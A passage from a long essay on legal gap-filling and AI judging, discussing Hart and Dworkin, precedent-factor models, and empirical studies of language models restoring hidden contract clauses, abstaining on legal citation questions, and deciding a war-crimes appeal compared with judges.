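Riggs v. Palmer fits less neatly into Hart's chapter. No word in the statute was vague, since Palmer's document was clearly a will and it named Elmer. The case resembles Fuller's truck more than the roller skates. Hart can still explain it through the legislators' unfinished aims. They had decided that a dead man's written wishes should prevail over his relatives' disappointment, but had never weighed those wishes against the public interest in not rewarding murder. The court did, and its decision changed the rule for later cases. Hart later accepted that the maxim against profiting from one's own wrong was already law, because courts had regularly invoked it. He also thought the case counted against Dworkin's sharp contrast between rules and principles, since a rule that a principle can outweigh is not all-or-nothing. The maxim had no fixed weight, so a clear statute could have outweighed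 it, as two of the seven judges thought it should.

Dworkin objected that law made by judges is unfair to losing parties, who learn of it only after they have acted. Hart answered that retrospective law is unfair when it upsets justified expectations, which Elmer could hardly claim to have had. An employer who had closed his accounts in good faith after the cook's death would have a better complaint, although he could not have been confident of winning on a question no court had decided.

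Later courts have extended the ruling in *Riggs*. New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) reports the case of Brandon, whose wife, Deanna, died after he had killed her mother. He stood to receive the mother's estate through his wife. The court cited *Riggs* and refused to let him inherit it. Dworkin would describe this as another chapter of the same novel, and Hart as the widening of a rule. The court's order is the same on either description, so the outcomes of cases cannot show which description is right.

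### What judges may do with a gap

Legislators have had to tell judges what to do in such cases while this debate continues. In 1790 the French revolutionaries, who distrusted judges, told them to refer doubtful questions of law to the legislature. The Civil Code of 1804 did the opposite. Under Article 4, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent or obscure can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, treat this as a general duty of judges, who may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear") even when the law has a gap. Under this duty, an automated judge that detected the gap in the daughter's case could pass the case to a person, but the court would still have to decide it. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can detect such gaps, using missing contract terms and missing authorities.

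A court can meet its duty to decide by dismissing any claim for which the claimant cannot show a legal basis. Criminal courts generally have to acquit on this ground, because an act is a crime only if the law already made it one. In private law, the same approach favours whoever holds the money. The employer would keep the dead cook's wages, and the woman who found a snail in her ginger beer would have lost because she had no contract with the manufacturer. This policy is also the easiest to automate, since the program needs only a default answer for cases that match no rule, but that is a poor reason to adopt it.

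Under Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, a judge first applies the code according to its wording or interpretation. If the code contains no relevant provision, she applies customary law. If there is no relevant custom either, she decides by the rule she would make as legislator, guided by established scholarship and case law. Aristotle's judge asks what the lawgiver would have said about this one case, whereas the Swiss judge must choose a rule for all such cases. She could not use the daughter's poverty as a reason to award her the cook's wages. She might hold that wage claims pass to the heirs, who must file within thirty days of the death, but she would then have to apply the same rule to a rich heir. The code treats applying a standard separately from filling a gap. Where the code itself leaves a matter to the judge's discretion, Article 4 requires her to decide by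 justice and equity.

Parties can also authorise a tribunal to set legal rules aside and decide *ex aequo et bono*, according to what is fair and good. The International Court of Justice has this power only if the states before it consent, and none have yet used it. The United Nations model law on commercial arbitration likewise requires the parties' express authorisation. Linna and Linna single out such decisions as especially challenging for AI, though they survey the difficulties without testing any system. In one respect this setting may be easier, because two companies that name a language model as their arbitrator have given it the authority to choose, while a model used by a court would need to get that authority from somewhere else. But the companies lose any body of law against which to check the answer.

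### Analogy by factors

Common-law judges usually handle a gap in the law by analogy with decided cases, and researchers in AI and law have tried to make this reasoning exact. In the 1980s Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program for disputes about trade secrets. It described each case by features that helped one side or the other, looked for the precedents that shared the most relevant features with a new case, and produced arguments for both parties. The philosopher John Horty later developed the reason model, which explains when such precedents bind a court.

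Suppose courts have begun to excuse some late wage claims, and lawyers recognise four factors. Two favour the worker: the registry was closed on the last day (C), and the employer admits the debt (A). Two favour the employer: the worker waited until the last day (W), and the employer relied on the deadline, for instance by paying out his profits (R). The only decided case involved C, A and W, and the worker won because the registry was closed.

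That decision ranks the court's reason above everything on the losing side:

{C} > {W}

Extra factors in the worker's favour could not have hurt her, so any set that includes C also outranks W. A later court may decide a case as it likes, as long as the reason for its decision does not create a ranking that contradicts an earlier one.

| New case | For the worker | For the employer | Results consistent with the precedent |
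|---|---|---|---|
| The employer disputes the debt | C | W | The worker must win |
| The employer relied on the deadline | C | W, R | Either side may win |
| The registry was open, and the employer admits the debt | A | W | Either side may win |

If the employer only disputes the debt, a ruling for him would mean {W} > {C}, which reverses the precedent. If he also relied on the deadline (R), the court may distinguish the earlier case and rule for him, but its reason must be consistent with the precedent. It can hold that W and R together outweigh C, or that R alone does. If it relied on W alone, it would contradict the precedent, even though the result was permissible. If it instead ruled for the worker because of C, it would establish that {C} > {W, R}, and later courts would no longer be free to decide such a case either way.

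A program can check all this reliably. But where either side may win, the model gives no reason to prefer one result. A programmer could program the software to count factors, but no court has decided that two factors for the employer outweigh one for the worker.

The method fails more seriously when a case contains a factor that nobody has listed. Suppose a worker waits until the last day and then closes the registry herself with a false fire alarm. The program has no letter for this, so it records C and W, finds the precedent, and outputs that she must win. It will treat the question as open only after someone notices the alarm, adds it as a factor, and marks it as favouring the employer. *Riggs* was such a case, because an ordinary list of factors about wills would not have included murder by the beneficiary. A language model given the whole story might well flag the alarm, but there would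 still be two permissible results and no ranking between them, as there would be for a court.

It may also be unclear which side a new factor helps. If the cook waited until day thirty because she hoped to settle with her employer, one judge might blame her for the delay and another credit her for trying to avoid a lawsuit.

### A skill or a choice

If Dworkin is right, deciding a novel case is a skill, and a machine could be good or bad at it. It would have to know the legal history, propose a principle, measure how well the principle fits that history, and judge its moral merits. A system that can search every reported decision is closer than any human judge to Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge, at least in its reading. Testers could partly check fit by withholding some precedents and seeing whether the proposed principle accounts for them. They have no comparable check on the moral judgment.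 Volokh's panel of expert lawyers might be used to assess it, but only if the experts were good judges of what justifies the law.

If Hart is right, a skilled machine can learn which outcomes the law leaves open and what reasons bear on them, but choosing between them also requires authority. Hart compares a supreme court to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but he still has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and he can make a mistake. If the rule were that the score is whatever he chooses, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion". Likewise, a legislature could make an automated judge's decisions final without making them correct in plain cases. Where no decision is uniquely correct, the losing party has less reason to accept the ruling unless the machine's power to choose is legitimate. In *Introducing the "Hard" Problem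 of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law made by AI could have that legitimacy even if the reasoning were perfect.

Hart also gives an account of what it takes to follow a rule, which bears on Tasioulas's distinction between complying with a rule and merely conforming to it. He argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* that a person can follow a rule without thinking of it before acting. An expert chess player does this when she moves a piece, but unlike a baby who pushes the piece to the right square, she would cite the rule if challenged, and she criticises breaches of it, including her own. A machine could in principle meet this test. Hart warns that people can invent such justifications afterwards, and language models produce them very easily, so a well-written judgment is weak evidence that a model followed the rule. Better evidence would be that the model applied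 the same reason in later cases, including those where it led to an unattractive result.

Some writers expect better data to remove the problem. In *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, Deakin and Markou (2020) discuss Benjamin Alarie, a law professor and entrepreneur who predicts that more data and better inference will lead to a "legal singularity", with a legal system beyond any person's complete understanding. They read this as a proposal to stop settling disputes by legal reasoning. They also quote Giovanni Sartor and Karl Branting, who argued in 1998 that no simple rule-chaining or pattern-matching program could model judges accurately, because judges must produce acceptable solutions exactly where the facts or rules are controversial. This objection applies less clearly to language models, which are not simple programs of either kind. Hart's argument holds up better. Legislators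 could learn from good forecasts that toy cars are coming, but not how much they themselves value quiet against children's fun if they have never made up their minds. Even if a program put ten thousand imagined cases to them in advance, they would still have to choose, and some later case would probably not be among those they had considered.

### No correct label to learn from

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and language models face the same problem. A judge extends the pattern of past decisions to a new case, and a model extends the patterns in its training data, as when it completes "Once upon a" with "time". Sometimes several extensions fit the past decisions or training data equally well, so looking at more of that same material does not help to choose between them. Judges then turn to considerations such as justice, policy or principle. AI developers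 turn to alignment, the work of getting models to follow human values, for example by training a model to respect a written list of principles.

To train a program to predict judgments, developers give it past cases labelled with the correct answer, then test it on labelled cases it has not seen. It is unclear where the label for a novel case would come from, which makes both training and testing difficult for such cases.

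Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, study a narrower version of this difficulty. If a court refuses bail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial. The European Court of Human Rights has the same gap in its record, because a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases and only a few reach the 17-judge Grand Chamber, whose judgments are final. A developer who wants to predict the Grand Chamber's rulings must decide how to label the cases it never heard.

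The researchers took 5,902 Chamber cases and 191 Grand Chamber cases about the right to a fair trial, and tried nine ways of labelling the Chamber cases or leaving them out. For instance, they kept the Chamber's own verdict, copied the verdict of the most similar Grand Chamber case, or treated the seven judges' votes as separate expert opinions. For each approach, they trained the same type of model on cases from before 2015 and tested it on later ones. In one case, the models estimated the likelihood of a violation at 0.93 on average when training cases were labelled as violations if even one judge had voted for a violation. The average was 0.02 when the training data included only unanimous Chamber decisions. Steging and Zbiegień examined the case but found no clear reason for the difference.

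The models predicted poorly. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the usual labelling method, which keeps the Chamber's verdicts, scored about −5 on the 34 Grand Chamber test cases. The best method scored about 23, and scores varied widely with the choice of training cases. Some of the change from 0.93 to 0.02 may be noise from weak models, and 34 cases are too few to show which labelling method is best. The experiment still shows that a developer's choice, on which no court has ruled, can reverse a prediction about a fairly ordinary case.

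In *Riggs*, a hard case, five of the seven judges voted to disinherit Elmer, so the label depends on which of these methods the developer uses. If the label is the court's verdict, Elmer loses. If it is the average vote, the label is 0.71 in favour of disinheriting him. If one vote in his favour is enough, he inherits. If the developer keeps only unanimous decisions, the data will exclude *Riggs* and many other cases in which the law was unsettled.

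Steging and Zbiegień separate their problem from the philosophers' debate. If a Chamber case had gone to the Grand Chamber, it would have received a verdict there, though nobody can now know which. Truly novel cases pose a harder problem. On Hart's view, no label was correct before the court ruled, and the label afterwards records what the court chose. On Dworkin's view, a correct label exists, but the only way to find it is to do the reasoning that the developer wants to test.

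Famous cases are also poor tests. A current language model will very likely disinherit Elmer, but *Riggs* is in the textbooks, so the answer may show only that the model has read them. A dispute that arose after its training would be a fairer test. On either Hart's or Dworkin's view, testers could mark a model down in the daughter's case for inventing a precedent, overlooking the gap, or abandoning its reason when the next heir was rich. Hart would not let them mark it down simply for ruling against her. Dworkin would, if they could show that the best justification of the law supported her claim.

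## Filling gaps: what models recover and when they should abstain

Nobody can label a truly novel case with the right answer beforehand, but researchers can remove text from a document and keep it as the answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, did this with contracts. They took real agreements, hid a clause that the parties had negotiated, asked people and language models to work out from the remaining text what it said, and checked their answers against the original.

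American courts already make this kind of prediction when a contract omits something important. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a court first considers how likely the parties were to have used a particular term. It turns to community standards of fairness only if the parties had in fact reached no agreement. Many scholars have assumed that prediction is of little use to a court, because the rest of the document is weak evidence about a missing term. On that view, judges who claim to be completing the parties' bargain are mostly applying their own ideas of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman wanted to measure how well the rest of a contract predicts a missing term.

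### A truckload of bottles

In one of the contracts, a packaging company called CKS agreed to supply all the plastic containers that Milo's Tea Company needed. In the dispute Arbel and Hoffman invented, Milo's tells CKS that it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. CKS makes the bottles and stores them for several months, and then Milo's refuses to take them. The hidden clause let CKS bill Milo's for stock it held because of a purchase order or a forecast, for instance once CKS had held the stock for more than three months.

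Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers. Under two of them, Milo's owed nothing, either because the parties had not agreed to use forecasts for planning stock or because only signed purchase orders counted. Under the other two, Milo's had to pay, because CKS had relied on the projection or because the bottles had been in storage so long. Arbel and Hoffman scored reliance on the projection as correct. They concede that the storage answer is tempting because the clause mentions three months, so even an artificial gap left some room for argument.

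Lawyers did worse on this question than lay people. Most of those who got it wrong chose signed purchase orders, which Arbel and Hoffman call a sensible guess and very likely the industry norm. The models were right in 84 of 120 runs, about as often as lay people and law students.

Readers who answered correctly then had to say what price CKS could charge. The clause allowed either the current market price ($8,950 in this dispute) or the cost of raw materials plus storage ($6,400). All 84 model runs got this wrong. Of these, 81 chose $8,516, the price listed in the first section of the contract, and three chose an option that combined this price with the market price. People did far better. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that the listed price misled the models, much as the usual practice had misled the lawyers.

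### How well people and models did

The study used two other contracts, one between a talent agency and a rapper and one between a law firm and an injured worker. The readers were 465 lay people recruited online, 77 law students, and 48 lawyers and judges with a median of 18.5 years in practice. Arbel and Hoffman also ran six language models twenty times each. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

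Averaged over the three contracts, lay people identified the hidden term 55 per cent of the time, lawyers 59 per cent and the models 88 per cent. The difference between lawyers and lay people was not statistically significant. Individual models scored from 70 per cent (GLM 5.1) to 100 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6). People answered both the main question and the follow-up correctly about 26 per cent of the time and models 54 per cent, while random guessing would get both right 6.25 per cent of the time.

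Some of these gaps were easier to fill than those a court would face. In the rapper's contract, the hidden clause gave the agency its commission even if the show did not take place. A visible section said that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission, so a careful reader could find most of the answer without predicting anything. Lay people still got this question right only 32 per cent of the time, so part of the models' advantage may be that they read long contracts to the end.

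To test whether the models were using the contract text or relying on what such contracts usually contain, Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the title and the questions. Accuracy fell to 68 per cent, which is 43 points above chance, compared with 63 points when the models had the contract. This fits the study's estimate that about two-thirds of their success came from general expectations about such deals. Without the text, accuracy dropped almost to chance on the rapper's contract but did not drop at all on the other two.

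Arbel and Hoffman also rewrote each contract to favour the opposite side, leaving the questions unchanged. The models' accuracy fell to 60 per cent. Their predictions shifted with the new wording, but they often still predicted the usual arrangement when the text pointed away from it. Arbel and Hoffman note that 60 per cent is still better than any group of people managed, but the people were tested only on the original contracts.

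### Unusual deals

Three contracts are a small sample, so the study added 119 commercial contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator, most of them in 2026. A model outside the test group wrote the disputes and the answer options. The six models found the hidden clause 87 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did equally well on the 112 contracts filed after their training ended, so memory cannot explain the result for at least these two models.

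The models did best on standard documents, such as promissory notes (98 per cent), and worst on clauses that parties tend to negotiate individually, such as promises to cover the other side's losses (61 per cent). They were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the usual legal or market default, but 59.8 per cent when it didn't. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman treat the comparison as suggestive. The figures imply that only about 22 of the 119 clauses were unusual, so the overall score depends heavily on how many ordinary contracts the sample contained.

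All six models missed the same five contracts, whose hidden clauses each reversed a convention. One clause let a licensee transfer its rights to anyone without asking the licensor. All six models chose the same wrong answer on two of the five contracts.

All six models gave the same answer on 89 contracts in this sample and were right on 87 of them, so a court that trusted them whenever they agreed would have done well here. But their errors are strongly correlated, and Arbel and Hoffman warn that consulting several models provides replication rather than independent verification. The models may agree because they have learned the same convention. That helps a court when the parties wanted the conventional term, but it helps little when they wanted something else, and even less when they never agreed.

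### What the parties would have written, and what is fair

The injured worker's contract shows that a correct prediction can be far from a just decision. In the invented dispute, the worker has gone three months without wages. A day after he hires the law firm, his employer offers him $60,000 if he accepts immediately, and he does so without telling his lawyers. The hidden clause entitled the firm to its full fee if a client settled without its knowledge, so the correct answer, which the best models gave every time, is that he owes the firm a third of the money, or about $20,000.

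Suppose the contract had really contained no such clause. A model could still predict, probably correctly, that a law firm of this kind would have included one. The judge would also have to decide whether to supply the clause and so award the firm $20,000 for a day-old engagement, when it had no part in the settlement. The answer key does not cover that decision. If the stronger party usually drafts the contract, a court that always supplied the most likely clause would extend that party's advantage to matters it had forgotten to write down.

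Arbel and Hoffman distinguish contractual silences by their causes. The parties may have overlooked the problem, or they may have agreed about it but thought it not worth the cost of drafting. In these cases the rest of the contract is evidence of what they wanted. But sometimes parties know they disagree and leave the point open to get the deal signed. Arbel and Hoffman call these silences "true gaps", because there was never an agreement to recover. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, whom they cite, would fill such gaps in the defendant's favour.

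The study does not cover questions that are openly about fairness, true gaps, or points the parties did not want a court to settle. Arbel and Hoffman think true gaps are rare in contracts, but they guess that most live contract disputes involve parties who disagreed or did not want a court to fill the gap. Both could be true, because people tend to settle disputes whose outcome they can predict. If so, a method that recovers nearly nine clauses in ten might help with only a minority of the cases that reach a judge.

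Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge other limits too. A clause the parties wrote may have left traces elsewhere in the document, such as cross-references, that an unwritten term would not. Models may also miss the customs of small communities. They mention a court case between an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel over whether his Passover engagement obliged the hotel to hold a second Seder. For one-off deals like this, Arbel and Hoffman would not use a model unless the parties had asked for it.

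They suggest that researchers might also hide parts of wills, treaties and perhaps statutes. A tester could remove the inheritance provision from a wages statute and ask a model to restore it. A good score would show that the model knows what legislatures usually enact. In the dead cook's case, that would be useful evidence of what a reasonable legislator might want, but the legislature that passed her statute may never have decided the question.

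### The objection that there is nothing to measure

Arbel and Hoffman designed the experiment partly to answer critics of their earlier argument that language models could help courts interpret contracts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein replied in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that small changes to a prompt can reverse the result, and that even a perfectly consistent method might measure the wrong thing. They compare this second problem to finding the temperature of the sun's surface by surveying people who eat breakfast cereal. A bigger sample and a better questionnaire would measure those people's beliefs more precisely, but would not help determine the temperature.

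A tester needs an independent answer to check the model against, and the critics argue that there is none for questions of legal meaning. They discuss the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude the files of 37 US Supreme Court cases. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27, and Unikowsky often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. But if Claude can be right where the Court is wrong, agreement with the Court no longer measures accuracy, leaving only Unikowsky's opinion as a standard. The critics also don't accept persuasive writing as proof of sound reasoning.

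Hiding a clause from a model provides an independent answer to check its prediction against, but only on the question of what the parties wrote. Applying the result to a real gap also requires assuming that unwritten terms resemble written ones. Arbel and Hoffman defend this assumption by arguing that the parts of a deal depend on one another, so that the price, for example, reflects who bears which risks. That seems reasonable for terms the parties overlooked. It doesn't help with the injured worker's fee, where a judge might know exactly what the firm would have written and still refuse to supply it.

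Models can also make a choice of values look like a finding of fact. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the American judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Asking for the ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer. The reply may adopt one view of what the term should cover and leave out the rival readings the parties are disputing.

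Arbel and Hoffman want each side to offer a model's prediction as evidence and to disclose the model, its version and the prompt, so that the other side can run its own test and the judge can decide with reasons. They do not propose to replace judges, and they say their evidence does not support using models to draft decisions. Parties could also name a model in the contract, and would then probably run it before signing to see how it would fill each gap. Fewer gaps would then be accidental, and a court would have to ask whether both parties had accepted the model's prediction or one of them had disliked it and kept quiet.

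### When the right answer is missing

In every case, including the bottles case, one of the four answers was correct, and nobody could reply that the contract left the matter open. The study therefore did not test whether models can recognise a true gap. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) came closer to testing this, using case law.

American judges often cite an earlier case and state in brackets what it decided. CaseHOLD, a set of legal test questions, removes that statement and offers five candidates, one of which is genuine. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the genuine statement with a similar one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer.

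He tested six ordinary language models and four "decision models", which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives results for five of the ten. "Wrong pick" is how often a model chose a statement when none was right, and "needless abstention" is how often it chose "none" when the genuine statement was among the options.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on the original questions | Wrong pick | Needless abstention |
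|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 88.2% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 88.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | Decision model | 78.3% | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 77.6% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 67.4% | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev and GPT-6 Luna are almost equally good at finding the right statement when it is present. When it is absent, GPT-6 Luna picks a wrong one more than twice as often as Jev. Gemini and pplx-decider also score about the same on the original questions but very differently on the altered ones. A model's skill at finding the best available authority therefore does not reliably show how well it will notice that none is adequate.

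A model can choose among five statements just by ranking them, but to reject all five it needs a standard that even the best candidate can fail. In one question, a court declines to introduce a remedy that seems better for the appellant in hindsight "as a matter of equity", and cites an earlier case. When the genuine statement was removed, all six language models chose one about claims and remedies that a party had not pursued in time. Like the passage, it concerned remedies, but the court had not cited the case for it. Three of the four decision models correctly chose "none".

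A model's stated confidence also gives little warning that an answer is wrong. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna how sure it was of each answer. When it picked a statement although none was right, its confidence averaged 0.91 out of 1. A judge who reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have missed many of these mistakes.

Demir blames the way developers train and grade models, which rewards lucky guesses but not admissions of uncertainty. His own test illustrates the problem. On the altered set, a model that found every genuine statement but never abstained would score 68.6 per cent, higher than Jev's 63.9 per cent. It would also cite the wrong authority in all 1,670 questions that had no right one.

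Combining models reduced wrong citations but sent more questions to a person unnecessarily. On its own, Gemini gave a wrong citation in 18.4 per cent of the questions that Demir had set aside for this comparison. When he accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the figure fell to 9.4 per cent, but the share of questions that went to a person even though the genuine statement was present rose from 3.0 to 12.7 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary check, and Demir knows of no estimate of that for legal research.

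Most of the models tested were cheap, and Demir ran the language models at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger systems may do better. The test also covers only points for which the court had a real authority, which Demir removed from the list. In the case of the cook's daughter, no court has ever decided the question. A model that cannot tell when all five statements are wrong seems unlikely to detect such a gap, and even one that can might miss it.

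### Knowing why there is no answer

A system may be unable to answer because it lacks the text of the law, because it lacks a fact, or because the law does not settle the question. It should look up missing text, ask for a missing fact, and pass an unsettled question to a person. If it only replies "I don't know", the court can't tell which of these is needed. A reply that points out what is wrong with the question would be more useful to a judge. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, also counts such replies as abstention.

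*Beyond Case Law* (2026) shows that the value of abstaining depends on whether a model has the relevant text. When models answered questions about statutes from memory, those that abstained more often made fewer errors. GPT-4o abstained on about 15 per cent of the questions, while a small Qwen model rarely abstained and answered 37 per cent wrongly. Once the researchers supplied the full text, abstaining was a mistake because the text contained the answer. GPT-4o then gave a wrong answer only 1.3 per cent of the time, but it declined some questions it could have answered.

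Missing facts are a particular danger for people without lawyers, who may not know which facts matter. The cook might tell an automated registry that she filed on day thirty-one and never mention the flood. A good system would ask why she was late. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites an experiment in which models filled in omitted details with their own assumptions and answered 41 per cent of the time. It also cites a finding from *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason step by step made them on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining. Both findings date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

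When a fact cannot be established, the law usually has a rule for deciding the case anyway. If nobody can show whether the registry was open on day thirty, the judge does not need to abstain, because the burden of proof determines who loses. Linna and Linna point out that burden of proof rules are often complex and unwritten, and that a system which decided on weak evidence without applying them would bypass a basic part of a fair trial. So an automated judge should sometimes decide a case despite uncertainty about the facts. It should also refer some cases whose facts are clear.

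Some evidence suggests that models can detect when a legal question is open. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models and three human annotators answered questions about court opinions and dissents, with "Unknown/Hard to Say" as one of the options. Every model chose that option more often when one annotator disagreed with the other two than when all three agreed, and most often when all three differed. Most models also chose it in many places where a person gave a definite answer, so on this task they were, if anything, too cautious. Demir's test may be harder because it includes a tempting wrong answer, but real novel cases often include one too, such as a precedent that nearly fits.

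Because novel cases are rare in court, an overly cautious system would send judges many ordinary claims. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 wage claims raise a question the law does not settle, and the error rates from Demir's test carried over, which nobody has shown. At Jev's rates, the system would refer 14 of the 20 to a judge, together with about 257 ordinary claims. At Gemini's rates, it would refer 12 of the 20 with only about 41 ordinary claims, and decide the other eight as if the law were clear. At GPT-4o-mini's rates, it would refer three of the 20.

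Demir thinks the lawyer or firm using the tool, rather than the company selling it, should choose between these errors. In a court, litigants would suffer the consequences of a choice they hadn't made. The daughter's claim might be one of the eight, and if the judgment cited a precedent that nearly fitted, she and the employer might not realise that the question had been open.

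## Following the law or doing justice: models compared with judges

The daughter's claim is hard because the law gives no answer. The law does answer the cook's own claim, which is hard because the judge has grounds for disliking that answer. A judge who decides such cases by the legal rule alone is a formalist. Realists hold that judges also respond to fairness and consequences, and many of them think judges should. To find out what judges do, the Harvard law professor Holger Spamann and his co-authors gave federal judges versions of the same case file that differed in a few facts. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran later gave the same files to language models.

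### A war crimes appeal

One file came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes for sending men and supplies to an allied army that was attacking civilians. On appeal, he argued that he had never specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law required such "specific direction".

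Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, varied the precedent and the defendant. Some of the 31 judges received an earlier appeal decision that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that required it. Neither decision was binding, but a formalist would normally follow whichever one they received. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who regretted the violence and later helped run a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The defendants' conduct after the war should have had no bearing on whether they had aided crimes during it.

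The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy points but never mentioned what the defendant was like. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite American law schools, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

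In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model when they began. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results they report.

| Defendant | The precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
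| Defiant | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Defiant | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Most of the difference between the model and the judges comes from the top row, where the precedent supported convicting the remorseful man. Most judges let him off, but GPT-4o never did. In the other three rows, the model was within 16 percentage points of the judges.

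The judges upheld the remorseful man's conviction about twice as often when the precedent favoured him as when it was against him, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. This may be chance, since each figure is based on about eight judges. The finding that judges respond weakly to precedent seems more reliable, because *Judges in the Lab*, a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, also barely detected an effect of precedent.

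The model's 100 runs are more like asking one judge the same question many times than asking 100 judges. When Posner and Saran repeated the runs later with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. GPT-4o also upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that it should have reversed under the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards upholding the lower court because most real appeals fail.

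GPT-4o mentioned the precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations and never discussed policy, by which Posner and Saran mean a judgment's effect on future behaviour. The students raised policy in 63 per cent of their explanations and the judges in 16 per cent. The students and the model reached similar results, but the students apparently considered more than the precedent. In three cases a judge voted to reverse while giving reasons for upholding the conviction. Spamann and Klöhn later corrected the data, and the table reflects the correction. Posner and Saran found no such error by the model, though the judges had only an hour and the model had no deadline.

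### Attempts to make the model judge like a professional

Posner and Saran then tried to prompt GPT-4o into deciding as the judges had. They first asked it to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, on the theory that language models predict better than they decide. It answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth, so it no longer responded to the precedent and still did not respond to the defendant.

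The researchers then told GPT-4o that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that this did not reduce his guilt, and it voted to uphold his conviction even more often than before.

Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o Fuller's 1949 story, in which five judges with different legal philosophies decide the murder case of trapped cave explorers who killed and ate one of their party. GPT-4o predicted that two of the judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it, and one would be unable to decide. But when told to adopt each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. As a legal realist, it explained that following the precedent was good policy because a stricter test would make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance.

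GPT-4o did respond to the defendant's character when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. Its answers then differed between the two men by slightly more than the judges' had, which Posner and Saran count as a step towards human judging. But they also report that the model agreed more often with the remorseful man's conviction, the opposite of what the judges did. A final prompt telling the model to imagine being a subject in a social science experiment changed nothing.

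Posner and Saran repeated the original task on six newer models and ran GPT-4o again at other settings. Twelve of these fourteen repetitions were closer to the students than to the judges, and the two exceptions were both GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro, the most advanced model in the group, differed from the judges by about 59 percentage points on average and from the students by 33. A model that followed the precedent in every run would differ from them by about 58 and 35 points, so Gemini 3 Pro must have followed it almost every time, making it considerably more formalist than the students.

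Signs of sympathy appeared in some of the newer models. Of the eight repetitions on models that could read the whole file, three showed the judges' pattern and one showed the reverse. GPT-4o had seen only summaries of the precedent and of the trial judgment, which ran to about 164,000 words, and Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed subtle cues about the defendant. This explanation fits the design poorly, because those cues were only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. Its remarks about Horvat's reconciliation work also show that it had detected them.

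### A car accident and a cap on damages

The second case concerned a car accident, which is more usual work for an American judge than a war crimes appeal. Beatrice Parker was badly injured while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving, and a court put her damages for pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The crash happened in one of these states and both friends lived in the other. Rodgers then moved to Wyoming or South Dakota, where the case was heard.

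Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, took that to mean the state where both parties lived, because South Dakota's courts had used it that way. They also made either Parker or Rodgers more likeable, for instance by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. This gave eight versions, which they divided among 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes each.

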